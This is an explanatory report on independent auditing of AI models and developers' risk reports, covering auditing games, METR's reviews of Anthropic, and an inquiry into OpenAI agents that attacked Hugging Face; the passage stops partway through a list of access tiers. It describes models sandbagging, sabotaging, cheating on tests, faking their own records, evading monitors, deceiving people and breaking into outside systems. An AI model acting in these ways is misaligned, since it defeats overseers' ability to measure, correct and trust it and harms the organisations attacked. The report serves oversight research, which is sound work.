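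The averages don't show how much results differed between behaviours. One model criticised AI regulation whenever a user raised a specific law. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. A white-box tool that labels the model's internal signals pointed towards AI governance and raised the score to 8, while two of the bulk-prompting tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent find this, but when the agent made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

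The model that cheated on programming tests shows why access alone is not enough. A white-box tool correctly pointed to programming problems and the format of their inputs and outputs, but the auditing agent asked the model generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. An auditor with the same clue and more experience of coding agents would probably have given the model an impossible task to see whether it would cheat.

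### What AuditBench implies about access

These results complicate but do not refute Apollo Research's case for white-box access, described earlier. The best black-box tools still need more access than an ordinary account gives, because a chat window does not let a user write the start of the model's answer or remove the chat format. AuditBench also did not include a search of the training data, which Anthropic's agents relied on in the earlier game.

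The agent may also have been too weak to use the white-box tools well. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter the tools' raw output heavily before the agent could use it, and they expect more capable agents may use such tools better.

The scoring was generous, because an official who receives ten suspicions, one of them correct, still has to find out which one it is. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes a stricter rule for the same kind of agent, whose final report must name the planted preference exactly, for example a preference for owls. A report that the model "seems biased" counts as a failure. But the agent knows in advance that it is looking for some preference, a hint that the auditor of a commercial model doesn't have.

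### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark cannot measure how often auditors accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included harmless models, run by the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. Two of the five models sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages.

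The auditors first had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internals. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer to a test question, after which both sandbaggers showed their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An official who only needs to know what a model can do could still use this method, because the score after training is informative whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a short-term safeguard, though they warn that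 real sandbaggers may respond less readily than planted ones. They add that one team of auditors and ten models, five of them from a practice round, are too few to estimate error rates.

By the worked example's reasoning, a false-alarm rate like this game's would drive away the sincere companies that officials most want to attract.

An auditor did much better in a game at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless ones. An automated audit produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, which random guessing would do about once in 32 attempts.

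The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores much like those of the harmless models, and the audit's written summaries did not flag them. Their transcripts showed open sabotage in only a few of thousands of conversations. Bowman found these cases by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Averages like those in system cards can therefore hide the most important evidence, so an outside auditor also needs the transcripts.

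The test was easy in that the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did. But it was harder than a real audit because the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's commercial ones. If they had behaved as well, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs.

### Planted faults and real ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals in ways researchers can read, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. The way researchers plant a fault can also favour a particular tool. Plain-text continuation did best on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and been trained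 more strongly against confessing, no tool beat chat alone by more than about 2 percentage points.

The auditors in AuditBench also knew there was something to find. Someone auditing a commercial model has to decide when to stop looking, and may stop too soon.

Some real faults may be easier to find, however. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained their models directly to underperform, whereas a model that reasons its way to underperforming might reveal this in its written reasoning. But a model might also recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Treutlein and colleagues did not test a saboteur that does this, although Anthropic's newer models often recognise tests.

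The detection rates from these games are therefore more useful for comparing auditing methods than for estimating how many faults a real audit would miss. AuditBench's 58% does not imply that auditors would find 58% of the hidden faults in a commercial model.

### Who pays the auditor: the Gujarat trial

An auditor who finds a fault may still leave it out of the report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of this problem, done with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year.

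The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for a false report. But the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would typically cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

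The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group of 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 plants had a reformed one:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
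- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particles in the air, the auditors reported that 93% of plants complied, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over the limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible.

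Under the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to between 5% and 6%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group than at the others. The difference therefore came from the firms' working terms, rather than from the reform attracting more honest firms.

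### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For one common measure of water pollution, this is a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit for that measure is 30, and plants whose waste water received no further treatment averaged 191, so a fall of 43 would still have left the average plant far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

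A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the 0.21 fall. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the same plants had records of heavy pollution.

Most of the reduction in pollution from more honest audits came from the dirtiest plants, where an honest report was most likely to lead to a serious penalty. When the regulator acted against plants at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off their utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

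The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also explain why one part might fail without the others. If nobody re-checks the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency will keep winning work. If the fee does not cover the cost of measuring, even an honest auditor can't do the job.

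### What carries over to AI audits

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude over a longer period. AI also poses a more basic problem. Two laboratories can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but there is no agreed way to measure alignment. A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test, so an inspector who found a higher rate with a different test could not accuse the auditor of lying.

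Inspectors can still repeat an auditor's test with the same scenarios, model version and grading rules. In one respect this is easier than re-checking a factory, where pollution changes from day to day, because a developer can preserve a copy of the exact model. Repeating the test would reveal invented or selectively reported results, but not flaws in its design.

A regulator could also test auditors by mixing models with known faults, and some harmless ones, in with those it sends them. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by the economist David Rahman for secretly changing something that a monitor is supposed to notice and seeing whether the monitor reports it. AuditBench's models are public, so the regulator would have to plant new faults that auditors could not look up. The test would measure both missed faults and false alarms, but auditors who found the planted faults could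 still miss real ones.

The Gujarat trial is the strongest evidence in this section for changing who chooses and pays auditors, because it randomised the reform and measured what the audited plants did afterwards. Changing only who pays would not be enough in AI, because evaluators also depend on developers for access.

Random assignment may also be impractical with only a few qualified evaluators, whereas Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms. The regulator could choose the evaluator instead. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to understand a client, and an evaluator would probably need time to understand an AI company's internal systems.

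The evidence for deeper access is weaker and depends on the kind of access. Searching the training data helped Anthropic's agents find the hidden aim, and permission to train the models helped the auditors find the sandbagger they had missed. Control over prompt format raised AuditBench scores the most, while tools for reading the models' internal signals gave mixed results. If a developer will grant only some of these, an official could reasonably ask for the first three before access to the model's internals. The official should also budget for experienced people to read the transcripts, since the automated audit at Anthropic missed two of three saboteurs that a person then found in two hours.

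## Outside reviews of developers' risk reports and safety cases

Testing a model shows only how it behaved in the tests. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to use requires reasoning from those results, and that reasoning can be wrong even if every result is correct. Since 2025 Anthropic has published its reasoning about the risk of sabotage by its own models. It has also let METR see some of the confidential evidence and publish criticism.

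### Claim, evidence and argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasons that evidence is sufficient.

Suppose a developer claims that a bank can safely use its coding agent on payment software because the bank will almost never miss a deleted test. Its evidence is that the agent deleted tests in 2 of 10,000 trial tasks, and that a monitoring program caught 90 of 100 deletions staged by staff. The developer argues that the monitor will miss a tenth of the agent's deletions, so deletions will go unnoticed in only 2 of every 100,000 tasks.

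A reviewer can accept both results and still reject the argument. Staff may have staged obvious deletions, while the agent gives plausible excuses for its own, making them harder for the monitor to catch. If the monitor misses all of them, the true rate is 2 in 10,000, ten times what the developer claimed.

A risk report is broader because it covers models and practices across the whole company, including unreleased models. It can contain several arguments of this kind. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic treated misalignment, the automation of research and development (R&D), and chemical and biological weapons as separate dangers.

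### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The report defined sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the sabotage risk from the company's models was very low but not fully negligible.

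The report covered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might hide flaws in code to help a later model, corrupt a successor's training data, copy itself out of the company, or distort decisions in a government that uses it. For each one, Anthropic listed the factors that reduce the risk and estimated their strength. It also made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, its leading model when the work began:

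1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Serious sabotage would take ability, concealment and a lasting motive, so showing that a model lacks any one of these would make sabotage less likely, even if the claims about the other two were wrong. But the claims share some evidence, because Anthropic relied on reading the model's written reasoning to show both that the model could not hide a plan and that it had no dangerous goals.

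### The pilot review, October 2025

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR received the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds.

METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a dangerous ability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its chain of thought. METR published the checklist but did not have permission to publish Anthropic's answers.

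To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic appealed for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who did not substantially contradict the company. If one in ten relevant staff knew that an answer was wrong and would admit it, one interview would have a 10% chance of exposing the error, and ten would have a 65% chance.

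One of Anthropic's answers turned out to be wrong. It first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad intention may learn to stop writing it down. Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, but the correction still depended on its willingness to investigate.

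METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was low. It mostly agreed with Anthropic's claims about concealment and goals, but thought Anthropic was probably overconfident in them. A model might need to reason at length to plan an elaborate sabotage, but not to keep quiet about a bad goal or to notice that it is in a test. Training could teach it to do either without this showing in its written reasoning.

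METR also gave little weight to the auditing games described earlier, which Anthropic had cited as evidence that its audits work. METR was not surprised that auditors, especially those who could search the training data, caught a fault that was so common and easy to trigger. It remained unknown whether they would catch a rare or sophisticated one.

METR's criticism led to changes in the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, although a few of those were new.

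Anthropic asked METR to comment on the passages it had redacted from the public version of the report. METR judged whether the scope of the redactions and the stated reasons for them were acceptable, whether they were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any affected its disagreements with the report. METR accepted all the redactions. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described this missing information in general terms. METR could not directly verify the computing figures.

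### Claude Opus 4.6, February and March 2026

Anthropic wrote another sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and gave METR the full text, the internal team's draft review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version. Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft, and METR's updated review covers the 3 March version.

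Anthropic now made four general claims. It relied more on how it had trained and tested the model, and no longer argued simply that the model was unreliable at complex work.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's view in February | METR's view in March | An objection that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agreed | Agreed | The model's cheating is weak evidence of some misaligned goals |
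| Its alignment tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Agreed | Anthropic did not specify how much misbehaviour would count as evidence |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Uncertain | Uncertain | The model may recognise the tests as artificial |
| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under monitoring | Agreed | Agreed | Anthropic had few direct measurements of hidden reasoning |

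METR could agree that Anthropic's tests found no dangerous goals and still doubt that the tests would have caught a hidden one. An official who reads "our assessment found no evidence of dangerous goals" learns little without also knowing whether the model could have fooled the assessment. METR was uncertain about that both times.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none believed Opus 4.6 could be made into a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to Anthropic's system card, which is also public, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR suspected that the follow-up might have pressured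 them, and thought that such a small survey would not reliably catch worrying new abilities anyway.

METR learned other things only through private correspondence. Anthropic admitted to methodological problems in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported, which made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws. Anthropic also told METR that its scan for training exercises that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the exercises. Staff had looked over those and found nothing worse than in the rest.

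METR added its own evidence. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, but it warned that it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models. Preliminary tests also suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning turned off, so METR expected that Opus 4.6 could too.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A company deciding whether to release a model does not have that evidence.

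The absence of known incidents is also weaker evidence if people haven't looked for them thoroughly. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic discovered this only in August, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the case, and Anthropic noticed the gap while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. METR's remark about public use was still accurate, because the break-in happened in a test, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it had seemed in March.

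Anthropic's revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones, but both major objections remained. METR considered the five redactions reasonable, though it would have labelled one differently and thought Anthropic could publish part of another with little downside. METR also rephrased one minor point in its review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication altogether, and METR said it wanted to remove that right from future agreements.

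### A conclusion without enough support, May 2026

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating R&D was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". As with the sabotage report, METR published two versions of its review, the second to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

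METR objected that Anthropic had not shown the risk to be very low, but this does not establish that the risk was high. Officials have reason to ask for more evidence before relying on an unsupported conclusion. Given this finding, a developer would fail a standard that requires proof of safety but pass one that only requires the absence of proof of danger.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating in August 2026

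Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. It covered the period to 15 July and dealt mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The new rating accompanied Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

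In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The table groups them by the problem they deal with.

| Problem | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Models with strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model in general | Very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if it exists |
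| Severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Misalignment that someone has engineered deliberately | Risk is low |
| Dangers missing from the analysis | Threat modelling is sufficient |

Anthropic supports the words "very unlikely" in the third row with four weaker judgements. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each lead it to judge such misalignment "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately bad training and its review of the actual training each lead it to judge it "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they do not all fail for the same reason.

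Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden fault, then sees three reassuring results, each three times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one. If the results are independent, the suspicion falls to about 0.4%. If a faulty model that hides its fault well enough to produce one of the results would produce all three, they count as one result and the suspicion falls only to about 3.6%. Anthropic lists several limitations of its argument, including evaluation awareness, which could weaken several kinds of evidence at once. It also lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that they change suddenly as they grow.

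Anthropic said it raised the rating mainly because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026) instead emphasised what Mythos 5 had done in controlled tests, including misleading people about the quality of its work, trying to get around the limits of a test environment and shutting down a competing agent. The explanations are compatible, because this behaviour and the incidents both make it harder to be confident that Anthropic knows its models' faults.

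Anthropic rates the risk from its newer models as "low" but gives no probability for this rating or the earlier one, so an official cannot tell from the labels whether the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

### Two reviews of the August report

METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report on 20 October and the R&D section on 5 November. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's checks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi wrote that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

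METR had much more information for its review of the R&D section, including a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data, because it was also studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so it disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company had come to the danger that the threshold is meant to warn of.

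Anthropic's redactions were heaviest in the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, and said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

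ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported METR's main finding, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show rivals how to achieve it too.

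The October review had no redactions and the November study had many, but this does not make the October review better evidence. A company has little to redact when the reviewer has seen few secrets. Deeper access makes the reviewer's judgement better informed, but the public has to take more of it on trust. A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted version.

METR's reviews also left out the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which contained what The Next Web thought was the most serious disclosure. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters meant to stop a model from helping to build such weapons had not run on its contractors' conversations with its models. An official who heard that METR had reviewed the Risk Report could wrongly assume that it had examined this failure.

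### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a risk assessment METR wrote itself, not a review of a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could cause harm intentionally.

Each company answered a questionnaire, supplied non-public evidence and let METR test internal models with access to their chain of thought. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR then gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it could publish. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore tell whether the public text omits anything important to those conclusions, but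 not whether a company withheld information from METR.

METR organised its findings around means, motive and opportunity. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that the companies' agents plausibly had all three, enough to start a small rogue deployment (agents running without the company's permission), but could not have made it very robust. METR drew on 44 documented cases of misalignment. It also found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

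This format has two advantages over reviewing a developer's own argument. METR decides which question to answer, so a company cannot keep METR from examining a weakness by omitting it from its report. METR can also compare evidence from several companies, which helps distinguish a problem with one company's training from a problem common to current models.

METR's assessment excluded the possibility that agents might undermine human control indirectly, whereas Anthropic's sabotage reports considered a model that quietly does poor safety research. METR's assessment also covered internal models that the public might never use. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only the company's staff can use it. Outsiders have also tested the monitoring of agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new weaknesses at both.

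### Safety cases before training

Anthropic's reports describe models that already exist. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed writing safety cases before a frontier training run begins. That is harder, because the developer has no finished model to test and has to predict its behaviour from earlier or smaller models.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it was similar to Opus 4.5. METR reviewed this argument and, after seeing confidential details of the training, thought the differences might be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to offer strong assurance. The previous model would offer even less assurance if a training run changed more.

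A developer can support some claims better than others at this stage. It can test in advance whether the training environment is sealed off from the internet, whether an agent could switch off its monitor, and whether staff can stop the run quickly. These tests do not require predicting the model's goals, but safeguards that pass them may still fail against a model that is better at breaking out than the testers were.

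An early safety case would also let outsiders compare the company's forecasts with what happened. In its pilot review, METR advised Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance. If a company predicted in writing, before training, which tasks a new model could and could not do, and gave those predictions to a regulator, repeated errors would be a reason to distrust its next safety case.

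### How far to trust a review

Anthropic changed its reports after METR's criticism, and METR publicly disagreed with it several times, which is good evidence that the reviews are more than publicity. The reviews are also evidence about Anthropic, which could have vetoed some of the criticism but did not, and which kept inviting METR back. As in the audit example, a company that expected METR to expose something much worse would have had more reason to decline a review.

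But METR works from what the company gives it. If Anthropic had lied on the assurance checklist, METR could have caught the lie only through a contradiction in the other material or an employee willing to speak. An accurate answer can also mislead if nobody at the company has looked for the problem, as with the first scan for incidents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists several lapses that Anthropic disclosed in August, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A reviewer who reads just the report learns about such lapses only if the company has noticed them and chosen to include them.

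The company also chooses the reviewer and can end the relationship, so the conflicts of interest described earlier apply here. A reader cannot tell from the published text whether the reviewer softened a criticism because of them. A government could commission a second reviewer to examine the same confidential material and compare the two verdicts.

Before relying on a review, an official should ask the reviewer:

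- Which sections and which version of the report did you read, and how long did you have?
- Which facts did you check yourself, and which did you accept from the company?
- Could the company veto the review, and did it remove anything that affected your conclusions?
- Do you think only that the conclusion is true, or also that the published evidence supports it?

METR's answer to the last question has varied. For Opus 4.6, it accepted Anthropic's conclusion on sabotage but found several of the arguments weak, and part of its confidence came from weeks of public use without major incidents. An official who accepts that conclusion is therefore relying on that record of public use and METR's judgement, as well as Anthropic's safety case.

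## Evaluators working inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the company for a period, with access to its systems and staff. The evaluator can look around and ask for more, while a reviewer who works from documents can study only what the company has found and decided to send. OpenAI tried a short version of this arrangement in the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

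### The Hugging Face investigation

During a hacking test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they mainly aimed to learn how the test's scoring program worked so they could fool it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, working at OpenAI's offices, investigated the attack.

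The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' runs | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know how complete the data were |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Much more about the agents' reasoning, but with most of the activity still missing |
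| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete account of the period they were examining |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much these left out, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the board. On the last visit, the investigators could trace 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

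The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the last visit that some agents had faked parts of their own records, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. A report written after the two planned days would have missed this. About 7% of the transcripts contained fakes, but all those METR found were small tests.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions, one of which it had added, and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators therefore did not examine the agents' use of similar message boards since May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems, and they could not run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident,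 METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data.

Even with access to the transcripts, three people could not read them all. Many ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If each had been only a million tokens long, or about 750,000 words, reading all 1,300 would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the attacking agents. Sol made mistakes, such as describing how an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description without making clear that this was deceptive. METR wrote that it could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

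### What OpenAI removed and what METR held back

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used its deactivated model. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

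OpenAI's comments went beyond confidentiality, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, METR admitted that while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, it was aware that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It said this had affected its judgement calls, but that it stood by its substantive claims.

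Readers cannot tell which judgement calls went OpenAI's way. The report includes findings that embarrassed the company, so the pressure on METR probably affected wording and emphasis more than the main facts. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The pressure came from every developer's freedom to keep investigators out next time. A legal duty to admit investigators after a serious incident would remove that freedom, but paying METR from public funds would not.

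### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, this was the first step in his plan to slow the improvement of AI models. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi describes the commitment as giving embedded evaluators "employee-level access", and critics came to judge both companies by that standard.

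The pledges also covered publication. According to Reuters, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". The White House accord that both companies signed at the end of the month included independent evaluation but did not specify how evaluators should work.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions that month in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Control of findings would have spared METR some of the pressure it described in August, and broad access would have given it the full set of transcripts sooner.

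### The October dispute over publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

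Both safeguards would make evaluations less informative. Employees are less likely to admit a problem to an outsider while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder for one team to compare them, as METR did in its report on four developers. It would also hurt small evaluation groups more than large consultancies, because a small group may not have enough staff to form separate teams.

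Some facts are both trade secrets and evidence of risk. For example, a developer might find a training method that makes its agents more capable but less likely to write down their reasoning. A competitor would like to know the method, and an evaluator needs to know it to judge whether monitoring still works. Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that such overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

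Anthropic replied that the accusation did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

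A company's right to redact can work much like a right to approve if the company alone decides what is confidential. Reuters saw a contract whose terms could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. An evaluator is better protected if the contract lists in advance what counts as confidential and lets the evaluator say publicly that a redaction went too far. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

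### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms the next day. As Reuters reported, the company is developing three levels of access:

- **First tier.** Evaluators carry out narrowly defined investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier.
- **Second tier.** Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
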